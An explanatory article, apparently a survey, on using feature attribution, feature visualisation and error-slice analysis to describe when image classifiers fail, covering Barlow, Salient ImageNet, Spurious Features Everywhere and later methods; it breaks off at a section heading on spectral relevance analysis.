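# Using feature importance and feature visualisation to describe when machine learning models fail

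## What a failure condition is and how features supply one

A failure condition is a short description, in terms a person understands, of inputs on which a machine learning model makes more errors than usual. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical hypothetical example, a traffic-light detector whose error rate is 20% higher when the picture shows rain and low light. An engineer can use that description to decide which pictures to collect next. Overall accuracy doesn't show this because it averages results across all conditions. The paper also cites failures of this kind in commercial products. A system for reading emotions from faces systematically failed on young children, and gender classifiers had much higher error rates for women with darker skin.

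Finding such conditions has usually required people to label every image with attributes such as the weather, or the age or skin tone of the person shown. This is slow and expensive, and the labels may omit the attribute that affects the model's performance. Researchers have therefore turned to two tools originally developed to explain models in general. Feature attribution scores how much each input or internal feature contributed to a result. Feature visualisation shows what an internal feature responds to. Either can suggest a description of the failure condition, such as "no visible buckle" or "snow in the background", but someone then has to check whether the model makes more errors on images that fit the description.

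### Error rate and coverage

A slice is the set of examples that meet a condition, and its error rate is the share of them that the model gets wrong. The base error rate is the same share for the whole group under study, which might be a full test set or only the photographs of purses. Error coverage is the share of all the model's errors in that group that fall inside the slice. Suppose a detector makes 500 errors on 10,000 images, a base error rate of 5%, and an engineer has three candidate conditions:

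| Condition | Images | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked lens, at night | 10 | 8 | 80% | 1.6% |
| Outdoors | 8,000 | 410 | 5.1% | 82% |
| Rain and low light | 800 | 200 | 25% | 40% |

A cracked lens at night nearly guarantees an error, but fixing that fault would leave 492 of the 500 errors in place. "Outdoors" contains most of the errors only because it contains most of the images. Rain and low light is the most useful of the three conditions, because 8% of the images contain 40% of the errors. A slice's coverage divided by its share of the images equals its error rate divided by the base rate (here 40/8 and 25/5, both 5). Either coverage or error rate is easy to maximise alone, since a single misclassified image has an error rate of 100% and the whole test set has a coverage of 100%. Singla and colleagues therefore set a threshold on each and rank slices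 by the product of the two.

The "20% higher" in the traffic-light example presumably means percentage points, the unit in which Singla and colleagues report their measured increases, so an error rate of 5% would rise to 25%, not 6%. A condition also doesn't have to predict failure to be useful. In another of their illustrations, the model errs on 45.4% of a slice against a base rate of 20%. The model is still more likely to be right than wrong on an image from that slice, but an engineer can use the slice to decide where to look.

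Papers define error slices differently. *GH-ESD* (2025), which deals with finding and outlining objects in images, counts a subgroup as an error slice when its average error exceeds the overall average by a set threshold, with no requirement on coverage. The error can be a matter of degree, such as how poorly a predicted outline overlaps the true one. *HiBug2* (2025) describes error slices as subsets of *failed* samples that share visual attributes. That wording can mislead because it leaves out the correctly handled examples, which are needed to tell whether an attribute is linked to failure. If 60% of the traffic lights a detector misses stand against open sky, the miss rate is higher against open sky only if fewer than 60% of all traffic lights stand against it.

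There are also so many possible conditions that some small slices will show a high error rate by chance. Thirty yes-or-no attributes give 1,740 conditions that combine two of them. *HiBug2* reports about 500 distinct error slices for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A list that long needs checking on fresh data before anyone acts on it.

### What counts as a feature

Researchers use the word "feature" for several things, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this makes results hard to compare. An input feature is a measured quantity that the model receives, such as an applicant's income, a word in a review or a pixel. For images, input features can also be larger than a pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists square patches, superpixels (groups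 of neighbouring pixels of similar colour) and the outlines of whole objects. A learned feature is a quantity that the network itself computes, such as the activation, or output value, of one unit. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace of a layer's activations as a feature, but require separate evidence to show whether it means anything to a person. A concept is a named attribute that a person can recognise in an input, such as "furry" or "rainy".

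A failure condition has to be expressed in concepts, because nobody can use "feature 1456 below 0.36" to decide what to photograph. This is often trivial with tabular data, where the columns already have names and "income below 20,000" is already a usable condition. It is harder with images, because no single pixel means rain. Learned features lie somewhere in between. Some correspond to a concept and some do not, so a person or another model has to look at each one and name it. A wrong name makes the condition wrong even when all the counts are right.

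### Scoring features by attribution

In a linear model, the simplest case, the output is a sum of terms, each a coefficient times the value of a feature. Mucsányi and colleagues use this model to distinguish two quantities that can both be called importance. The product is how much the feature contributed to a particular output. The coefficient is how much the output changes per unit change in the feature. A black pixel has the value zero, so it contributes nothing to the output, though brightening it might change the output a great deal. Feature importance is the general name for scores of either kind, often averaged over many examples.

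Neural networks are not linear, and the main families of attribution methods work around this in different ways. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) treat the network as linear in the immediate neighbourhood of one image. They use a single backward pass through the network to compute the gradient of the class score, which is its rate of change with respect to each pixel. They then draw the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel over the image as a heatmap, which they call a saliency map. In an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, raising the red value of one pixel from 232 to 233 might lower the score for "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%, and that drop is roughly the pixel's gradient. The gradient is exact only for a very small change to one pixel at a time. Removing a whole field of snow is a large change to thousands of pixels together, and the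 gradient may not predict its effect well.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output score among the input pixels. The output unit starts with the whole score as its "relevance" and passes it back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed during the prediction (its activation times the weight of the connection). If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received inputs of 2 and 1, then 4 goes back along one connection and 2 along the other. An input with the opposite sign to the total receives a share of the opposite sign. This repeats layer by layer down to the pixels, and the total stays constant, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Bach and colleagues point out that a constant total does not guarantee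 a meaningful division, because many ways of dividing the score preserve the total and some of them make no sense.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, define them for models as follows: reveal the features one at a time, credit each with the change it makes to the model's expected output, and average over all the orders in which the features could arrive. With two features there are only two orders. Write v(…) for the expected output when the model has the features in the brackets. The Shapley value of feature 1 is then

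½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)],

the average of its effect when it comes first and its effect when it comes last. Take a model that predicts the risk of default on a loan. With no information it gives 10%; with the applicant's income alone, 14%; with the applicant's debt alone, 20%; with both, 40%. Income gets half of 4 plus half of 20, which is 12 points. Debt gets half of 10 plus half of 26, which is 18. Together they account for the whole rise of 30 points, including the part that appears only when low income and high debt occur together.

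*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) showed that six earlier attribution methods all explain an output as a sum of feature scores, and proposed Shapley values, under the name SHAP, as the quantity these methods approximate. Lundberg and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem that only Shapley values, among methods of this kind, meet three requirements at once: the scores add up to the output, a feature with no effect scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

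The theorem doesn't define what it means for the model not to have a feature. A loan model needs a number in the income column even when income is treated as missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common approaches. One uses incomes drawn from reference data, regardless of the applicant's other known features. The other averages over incomes typical of people who share those features. The two agree only when the features are independent, and income and debt are not. Every attribution is a comparison with some such reference, so a different reference can change how the features rank.

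In describing failures, the quantity one attributes to features matters as much as the attribution method. Most heatmaps show what pushed the model towards an output such as "wolf", whether or not that output was correct. Lundberg and colleagues also apply Shapley values to the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. A positive score then means that the feature made this prediction worse. A feature can have the largest effect on the output in every example and still lower the loss on nearly all of them, so a list of the most important features is not enough to identify those likely to cause failures.

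### Showing what a learned feature responds to

Attribution scores the parts of a single input, while feature visualisation looks for inputs that strongly activate a single learned feature. There are two ways to find these inputs.

One way to visualise a feature is to build an image by optimisation. The network's weights stay fixed while the procedure starts from a blank or random-noise image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the chosen activation. Simonyan and colleagues did this for whole classes, maximising the class score minus a penalty on large pixel values. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that plain optimisation tends to produce images full of fine, meaningless patterns, which excite the unit strongly but do not occur in photographs. Practitioners therefore add constraints, such as penalising fine-grained noise, jittering and rotating the image between steps, or restricting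 the search to images that a generator network can produce. Strong constraints give realistic pictures but leave some doubt about whether a pattern came from the network under study or from the constraint.

The other way is to run real images through the network and keep those with the highest activation. These images are natural and varied, but they also contain details unrelated to the activation. Optimisation avoids this problem because it adds only what raises the activation, but it usually yields one extreme example. In one case from *Feature Visualization*, the single optimised image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. Further images, optimised to differ from one another, included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the feature detected fur texture instead. Real images supported this, including one of a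 spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. An engineer who had seen only the first image would have written "dogs' heads" into the failure condition.

Some units have no single name that fits. Another unit in the same article, for example, responds to cats, foxes and cars. One proposed explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so one unit may respond to several features. A failure condition based on the unit above would have to list "cats, foxes or cars" to describe it accurately.

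### Association, use and cause

Suppose an engineer writes, "The classifier fails on purses without a visible buckle." A colleague could read this as any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. It could mean that errors are more common among purses without a visible buckle, that the model uses the buckle to recognise purses, or that the missing buckle causes the errors.

Counting is enough to support the claim about how common errors are, provided we have the feature's value and the model's prediction for every purse, including those the model got right. Showing that the model uses the buckle requires an intervention, which means changing only the buckle and checking whether the output changes. To show that the missing buckle causes the errors, the intervention must correct the model's answer on images it misclassified. For example, painting a buckle onto a misclassified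 purse should make the model classify it correctly.

Either claim can be true without the other. Purses without a visible buckle may mostly be purses half hidden under an arm, in which case the error rate is higher but painting in a buckle changes nothing. Conversely, a model may rely heavily on buckles and make almost no errors, if almost every purse it is given has one.

Joshi and colleagues organise such claims on a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associations are at the bottom, the effects of interventions are in the middle, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular case, are at the top. They hold that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung above, and illustrate this with language models that refuse harmful requests. If the activations in some layer predict refusal, the layer may still play no part in producing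 it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they matter for the prompts tested, though perhaps not for new ones. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a fixed image classifier, since anyone can edit an image it failed on and run it again. The difficulty is in changing only one feature, because a painted buckle also alters texture, brightness and outline.

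An attribution does not fit neatly on any of these rungs. Sarpong and Commey class most attribution methods, including all gradient methods, as associational, and warn that the scores become causal only under assumptions that users rarely state. Mucsányi and colleagues instead treat the gradient as the true effect of a tiny change to each pixel, which sounds like an intervention. Both can be right, because the gradient describes how the network's output depends on its pixels near one image, but not what would happen if the snow were gone. An explanation is faithful when it correctly states what the model's behaviour depends on, and a heatmap can be exact about pixels and still lead its reader to an unfaithful explanation about snow. Visualisation has a similar gap. Shi and colleagues note that a feature people can describe well in words need not be one that the network uses.

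### The wolf and the snow

The best-known example of an attribution that exposes a fault comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the attribution method LIME. LIME perturbs one input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a small linear model to them. For an image, this identifies the regions that counted most for the prediction. To see whether people would notice a bad classifier, the experimenters deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

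They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Every student saw the images first without explanations and then with them, so some of the change may come from looking twice, but the rise from 12 to 25 is large.

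The students correctly learned that the model uses snow, since the experimenters had built it that way. Nobody measured an error rate for snow, and in the ten images "snow" alone is not a failure condition. Five images show snow and five do not, with one error in each group, so the error rate is 20% either way. The failure conditions are "huskies on snow" and "wolves without snow", which combine the background with the true label. The attribution showed only that snow mattered, and getting from there to these conditions took some reasoning. Measuring how often the model fails on huskies in snow, and what share of its errors they make up, would require a test set with enough of them.

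### Two kinds of faulty reliance

Snow is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the correct label in the data but has no causal connection to it. Singla and colleagues give the example of food on plates; a classifier that relies on food may miss an empty plate. They distinguish this from giving too much weight to a feature that does belong to the object. For example, a buckle is part of many purses, but a model that relies on it and does not use the handle, shape or leather misses a purse when the buckle is hidden.

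Error counts do not distinguish a spurious feature from an overemphasised one. With both empty plates and purses without buckles, the error rate rises when a feature is absent. Singla and colleagues leave people to judge which fault is present, and they suggest a different remedy for each. A spurious background calls for adding training images with other backgrounds, while an overemphasised buckle calls for masking the buckle in some training images so that the model has to learn from the rest of the purse.

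Spurious features can also improve the test score. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a model relying only on such features can do well on test data from the same source as its training data, as long as the features still coincide with the labels there. If all the wolves in the test set stand in snow and none of the huskies do, the wolf classifier makes no errors, so there are none to analyse. The condition "huskies on snow" then has a coverage of zero on the test set, but it may account for most of the failures when the classifier is used in winter.

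## Error analysis of image classifiers with visualised features

ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for training and comparing image classifiers, has about 1,300 training pictures of purses. It does not record which of them show a buckle, so researchers cannot count how often a classifier fails on purses without one. Barlow, a method developed by Singla and colleagues, works without these labels. A neural network turns each photograph into 2,048 learned features, and a decision tree finds the feature that best separates the failures from the successes. A person then looks at pictures to work out what that feature responds to, which is much less work than labelling 1,300 photographs.

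### Features from a robust network

The classifier under inspection in the purse example is a standard ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 50 layers. Barlow takes its features from a second ResNet-50 that went through a different kind of training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on each image. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of the image that an opponent could produce by changing the pixels a little:

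minimise, over the weights, the average of [ max loss(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 3 ].

Here x is the image, y is its label, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Researchers call the resulting network robust. It cannot depend much on faint patterns that people don't see, because the opponent could erase or fake them.

A robust network's features are much easier to visualise, because plain optimisation changes an image in ways that people recognise, without the added constraints that a standard network needs. However, robust networks are less accurate. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports 57.4% accuracy on ImageNet for its robust ResNet-50 and more than 80% for the standard models listed beside it. Few engineers would deploy such a network, so Barlow uses it only for its features. Singla and colleagues accept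 that these features describe the data and need not be part of what the inspected model computes.

### From a set of errors to a rule

Barlow analyses one class at a time and can group images either by their correct label or by the model's prediction. For the class "goldfish", the errors in the first grouping are goldfish that the model classified as something else, and the errors in the second are other things that it classified as goldfish.

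Within a group, Barlow ranks the features by their mutual information with failure, which is how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about whether the model got the image wrong. It then fits a decision tree to the top 20. Each split in the tree tests a condition such as "feature 1456 is below 0.3641", chosen to separate errors from correct answers as well as possible. Trees have at most three levels, because people can keep only a few conditions in mind at once. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule, and Barlow reports it if the images that satisfy it include enough of the errors and have a high enough error rate.

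An engineer then sees three views of the feature behind the rule. The first is the set of images that activate it most. These images often have several things in common, and in one example they all showed sky, water and ground. The second is a heatmap of the feature over each image. In that example it fell on the ground, which identified what the feature responded to. In another example, the heatmap fell on a monkey's body in one image and on its tail or face in others. The third view helps in such cases. Barlow starts from a real photograph and changes its pixels over 500 steps to increase the feature's activation, which exaggerates whatever the feature responds to. In the monkey example, the limbs and tail became more prominent. Crowd workers and practitioners could name most of the features they saw in this way.

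### The purse rule in numbers

The standard ResNet-50 misses 30.85% of the purses. Among purse images where feature 1456 is below 0.3641, the error rate is 41.79%, and these images account for 64.09% of all the purse errors. The heatmaps and altered images suggest that the feature responds to the buckle, and Singla and colleagues saw no buckle in a random selection of the errors from this group.

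These three percentages determine the whole split. Out of 1,000 purses, the model misses about 309. The slice contains 64.09% of those, or 198, which is 41.79% of the slice, so the slice has about 473 purses.

| Buckle feature | Purses | Missed | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 473 | 198 | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| High | 527 | 111 | 21.0% | 35.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 309 | 30.9% | 100% |

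The model still recognises 58% of the purses with a low buckle value. Knowing which side of the threshold a purse falls on removes only about 4% of the uncertainty, measured in bits, about whether the model will miss it. The coverage of 64% is also higher than the share of errors that a fix would remove. Even if the missing buckle caused the entire difference between the two slices, a perfect fix would only lower the error rate of the 473 purses to 21.0%. That would remove about 98 errors, roughly a third of the total, and leave about 100 among these purses.

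Singla and colleagues score a whole tree by its average leaf error rate, where a leaf is one of the final slices. The score weights each leaf's error rate by its error coverage. For the purses this is

0.4179 × 0.6409 + 0.2103 × 0.3591 = 0.2678 + 0.0755 = 0.3433.

The missed purses fall in leaves with an average error rate of 34.3%, counting each purse once. At least one leaf must therefore have an error rate at least this high. The tree's gain over the base error rate is about 3.5 percentage points.

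This score favours complicated trees. A leaf with e errors among n images contributes e²/n divided by the total number of errors, and splitting a leaf never lowers the sum. Even splitting the purses between two leaves at random would usually raise the score slightly. Singla and colleagues found that deeper trees score significantly better, but the formula guarantees some of that improvement.

The purse rule is one of the weaker rules for the standard model. The next table lists others from the supplement by Singla and colleagues, all grouped by label. The second column gives the name they chose for each feature based on the visualisations, and the share of images can be calculated from the other three figures.

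| Class | Condition | Base error rate | Error rate in slice | Error coverage | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | Little stitching visible | 10.7% | 30.3% | 97.1% | 34% |
| Hog | No pinkish animal | 33.2% | 68.4% | 78.4% | 38% |
| Pitcher | No handle | 34.4% | 62.5% | 55.3% | 30% |
| Tiger cat | No close-up face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 44.6% | 25% |
| Monastery | No greenery | 38.6% | 63.5% | 35.4% | 22% |
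| Maillot (a swimsuit) | Water | 65.9% | 75.6% | 48.2% | 42% |

The baseball rule is the most informative. The model still classifies 70% of the slice correctly, but outside the slice it misses only about one baseball in 200, so an engineer knows where nearly all the errors are. The maillot rule is harder to act on. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that ImageNet has two classes called "maillot", and choosing the other one counts as an error. Some of the 65.9% therefore probably comes from faulty labels, which new photographs of swimsuits away from water would not fix.

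### How many classes yield a rule

To see how often this works, Singla and colleagues built trees for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and took from each tree the leaf with the highest product of error rate and coverage. They counted a leaf as usable if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the base rate and it contained more than 20% of the errors.

| Model under inspection | Tree depth | Usable rule, by label | Usable rule, by prediction |
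|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 59.6% | 21.1% |
| Standard | 3 | 90.0% | 64.9% |
| Robust | 1 | 97.7% | 78.7% |
| Robust | 3 | 89.9% | 80.4% |

A single feature is enough to describe which objects the standard model misses in about three fifths of the classes, but it is enough to describe which answers to distrust in only about a fifth. The robust model does much better in three of the four comparisons, and the two models are level with grouping by label at depth 3. The robust model's lead is unsurprising because the features are its own, and the lead is some evidence that features taken from another model describe the standard model's failures less completely. With grouping by label, the robust model has fewer usable rules at depth 3 than at depth 1, presumably because a deeper tree splits the errors into groups too small to reach 20% coverage.

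Some of these rules could be due to chance. In a class of 1,300 images with 65 errors, a base error rate of 5%, a slice of 93 images with 14 errors would count as usable. A random set of 93 images has about a 0.02% chance of containing that many errors, but the procedure searches 2,048 features and can choose the best threshold for each, so it could still find such a slice by chance. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the purse rule, where the gap between the two error rates is about eight times its standard error.

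### What a Barlow rule does not establish

The statement "the model fails more often when feature 1456 is low" summarises a count and is correct for the images used. The statement "the model fails on purses without a visible buckle" includes several claims beyond that count.

The feature's name comes from images in which its value is high, but the rule applies to images in which it is low. A low value might mean that the buckle is missing, small, blurred or of an unusual kind. Singla and colleagues looked at some of the errors in the slice and found no buckles, but they do not report how many images in the whole slice lack a buckle, or how many of the correctly classified purses do.

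The feature also may not play any part in the standard model. When Singla and colleagues analysed the robust model's own errors on purses, the best single split used a different feature, which they named "strings". The robust model misses 72.8% of the purses overall and 92.6% of those with a low value for strings. The two networks share an architecture and a training set but fail under different conditions, so a feature that one has learned may not matter to the other.

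Singla and colleagues describe the analysis as correlational and leave causal tests to future work, but they also recommend repairs, some of which depend on a causal interpretation. One of their rules concerns images that the standard model labelled "Rhodesian ridgeback", a dog breed. Of these images, 20.9% showed something else, rising to 31.8% when a feature that seems to detect dog collars had a low value. They treat the collar as a spurious feature and suggest adding images of ridgebacks without collars to the training data.

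However, the rule could hold even if the model ignored collars. If ridgebacks in ImageNet wear collars more often than the animals the model confuses them with, a prediction of "ridgeback" is less likely to be correct when there is no collar. The suggested repair might then do nothing. Grouping images by prediction is especially prone to this problem because it mixes images with different correct labels.

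The last difficulty is that Singla and colleagues found and scored their rules on ImageNet's training images, from which the classifiers had already learned, and they report no test of any rule on held-out images. They used the training images because the validation set has only 50 images per class, which at the error rate of the purse class would give about 15 errors. Pooling the errors of several models doesn't help much. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports 12,458 validation images that at least one of its models got wrong, or about 12 per class.

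Errors on training images are also an unusual sample. The model was trained on these purse images with their labels and still gets 31% of them wrong, so the misclassified images may include unusually many with wrong labels or several objects in view. The purse rule could well hold on new photographs, but its error rate and coverage there are unknown.

### Salient ImageNet

Barlow relies on a model's errors to find features, so it misses a spurious feature that always coincides with the right answer in the data, as snow did with wolves. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) raises this objection to Barlow, an earlier method whose main author was also Singla, and selects features without considering the model's errors.

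Singla and Feizi ranked the robust network's features by how much each contributes to a class. The network's last layer is linear, so a feature contributes its activation times its weight to the class score. They averaged this contribution over the training images that the robust network assigned to the class and kept the five largest features. Doing this for 232 classes gave 1,160 pairs of class and feature. Five crowd workers examined each pair, using the same three views as in Barlow, and said whether the feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. In 160 pairs, the majority chose a separate object or the background, and Singla and Feizi count these features as spurious. They found spurious features in 93 classes. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five features were spurious.

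A name based on five images is useful only if the feature responds to the same thing in other images. For each spurious feature, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of the class with the highest activations and showed workers the top five and bottom five of those 65. In 152 of the 160 cases (95%), most workers said that the heatmaps focused on the same thing in both sets. But the bottom five still came from the training set and from the top 5% of activations, so the result provides little evidence about moderate or low values, which Barlow's rules usually concern.

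Singla and Feizi then added random noise to the region under a feature's heatmap and measured the drop in accuracy of a standard ResNet-50. They used noise instead of blacking the region out because a black patch is unlike anything in the training data, which alone might cause errors. The clearest case is the drake, a male duck, which the model normally recognises 95.4% of the time. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any region of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6.

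The drake is an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some feature of the object, but this compares the most damaging spurious feature with the least damaging object feature. Across all classes, four standard models lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects. Singla and Feizi conclude that the models do not distinguish between the two. That seems fair as a description of what the models rely on, although noise changes texture and contrast as well as hiding the water, and the heatmaps only roughly follow the outline of what they mark.

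The same group also used these features to measure and repair model failures. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang and Moayeri, 2022) sorted each class's images by the activation of its spurious features and compared the accuracy of 89 models at the two ends of the ranking. Classes with a large gap in one model tended to have a large gap in others. This is the best available defence of using features from another network, since it suggests that many of these weaknesses come from data the models share. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) used the heatmaps during training, for example by adding noise to everything outside the object. The best combination of methods raised accuracy under noise on the spurious regions by 11.84% and slightly improved ordinary accuracy.

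### Spurious Features Everywhere

Neuhaus and colleagues wanted a stricter test than adding noise. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict an object that is absent, and they looked for real photographs in which this happens. For example, a classifier should not label a photograph of a bird feeder as a hummingbird if it contains no bird.

They also began with a robust network, but replaced single units with combinations of units. For a given class, they multiplied each of the 2,048 features by its weight, so that the products add up to the class score apart from a constant. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these products vary most across the training images of the class. The class score of an image x becomes

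score(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + α₂₀₄₈(x) + constant,

where each α is the contribution of one component. A component that varies a great deal often picks out a subgroup of the images. For hummingbirds, the second component responds to a feeder, which is visible in 15% of the training images.

To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it, within a fixed limit, to raise α, so anything in the result came from the network and not from a photograph. They did this for the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. If an image shows a feeder and no bird, but the network confidently classifies it as "hummingbird", the feeder feature is probably harmful. A researcher then marked a component as spurious if its image mainly showed something other than the class object,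 the five most activating training images all showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. All 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

The test used OpenImages, a separate collection of nine million photographs. For each of 100 features, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted these photographs by α and selected 75 that showed the feature without the object. Two people had to agree on each photograph, and at least two of four classifiers had to misclassify it. The researchers then used the AUROC to measure how well a model's confidence in the class separates these photographs from real examples. For hummingbirds, the AUROC is the chance that a random photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird score than a random photograph of a feeder alone. A value of 1 means perfect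 separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the average over the 100 features.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |

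Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, partly solves the problem because some of the spurious features, including the bird feeder, have their own classes there.

This is much stronger evidence than Barlow's. The photographs are new and real, and the feature found in one network also causes errors in others. But the set includes only photographs that two classifiers had already misclassified, so the AUROC is not an error rate for bird feeders in general. The robust network also has the lowest score in the table, so a list of features drawn from it may exaggerate how much a more accurate model depends on them. Part of the gap in scores could come from using the robust network's own α to choose the photographs.

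The last column shows the effect of SpuFix, an intervention inside the network that removes a spurious component's contribution to the class score whenever that contribution is positive. In the robust network, this closes more than a third of the gap between 0.630 and a perfect score, so the components account for a good part of the mistakes. Accuracy falls by 0.6 points. For other models, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in the new network that best tracks the original component. The improvement is much smaller, 0.016 for the ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet. Either the matching is poor or most of that model's reliance on the feature comes through something other than the matched direction.

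The classifiers miss purses more often when the buckle is missing, but they also label pictures of a feeder without a bird "hummingbird". Ordinary test sets rarely include pictures of a feature without its usual object, so an analysis of test errors would not find this second kind of failure. Test errors can reveal it when two classes share a feature. For example, water jets appear more often with fireboats than with fountains in the training data, and the classifiers label many real fountains "fireboat".

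The two surveys also disagree about which spurious features exist. An extension of *Salient ImageNet* to all 1,000 classes used a looser criterion and listed 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but missed the bird feeder, the graffiti on freight cars and the foliage around koalas. Neuhaus and colleagues showed that all three also fool the robust network used for *Salient ImageNet*. The five largest units for a class often respond to nearly the same images, so a reviewer can look at all five without seeing the feeder. A class may have spurious features even if neither survey lists any for it.

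### Work from 2025 and 2026

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) has since extended the search for harmful features to vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. The method optimises an image so that the model answers "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a dam in this image?" while a separate object detector finds no dam. An image generator keeps the result looking like a photograph. The method then uses this image to search ReLAION-5B, a very large collection of images from the web, and keeps real images that cause the same error. It searches for images similar to each of these to check that the error recurs, then groups the images into clusters.

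Augustin and colleagues tested this method on three models and 380 kinds of object, along with a variant that searches with text written by a language model. Together, the two found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. Optimisation found things that the text queries did not. For "dam", the text queries led to waterfalls and other water, while the optimised images also led to cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet. People who checked a sample of the images found by optimisation saw the object in 5.2% of them and were unsure about another 7.8%. The average share of images that transferred to other models ranged from 11% for Llama 3.2-VL to 60% for one of the others.

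A cluster of images of bare feet is easy to describe, but the reason the model misclassified them may be unclear. Another cluster contains pictures of beads that a model classified as leopards. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the existence of "leopard beads", which have a spotted pattern, may be responsible, although the beads in the cluster are of another type. The description is enough to predict more errors of the same kind, even if we can't explain them.

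*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) looks for spurious cues without starting from learned features. It notes that the earlier rankings found no such cue for nearly two thirds of ImageNet's classes. A language model proposes objects that often appear with the target, such as a road with a fire hydrant, and an object detector finds images with and without each one. On the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues had tested, Qwen3.5 recognised the target in 97.0% of images with the strongest cue and 83.3% of those without it. When the target was absent, the model reported it in 18.8% of images with the cue and 1.9% of those without.

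These gaps are somewhat inflated because Hosseini and colleagues tried many cues for each class and reported the one with the largest gap, though they also checked the gaps against a random baseline. Starting from named concepts, as *CB-SLICE* (2026) also does, removes the problem of interpreting a feature but limits what the search can find. *SpurLens* discards cues that are hard for an object detector to find, such as sunlight, and cues that are part of the object, such as the screen of a laptop. It would therefore never have proposed the buckle on a purse.

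*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) also uses learned features, but takes them from an image generator. Altering a feature in the generator produces a new image for testing the classifier. The paper compares two models that detect glasses on faces. Spurious features were involved in 86 of 415 test images for a ResNet-50 and 113 of 168 for SWAG, a vision transformer with a reputation for robustness. All of the ResNet-50's layers were retrained for the task, but only the final part of SWAG was, so the difference may be due more to the training than to the type of network.

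## Grouping failed images by their heatmaps

Barlow and its successors describe failures using features from a second network, which the inspected model may not share. A heatmap comes from the inspected model, but it covers only one image. One gaze detector discussed below made errors on 5,371 test images, and an engineer looking through all their heatmaps would have to remember them well enough to notice that a few hundred had something in common. Clustering groups similar heatmaps automatically, so the engineer only has to look at a few groups and name them.

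### Spectral relevance analysis

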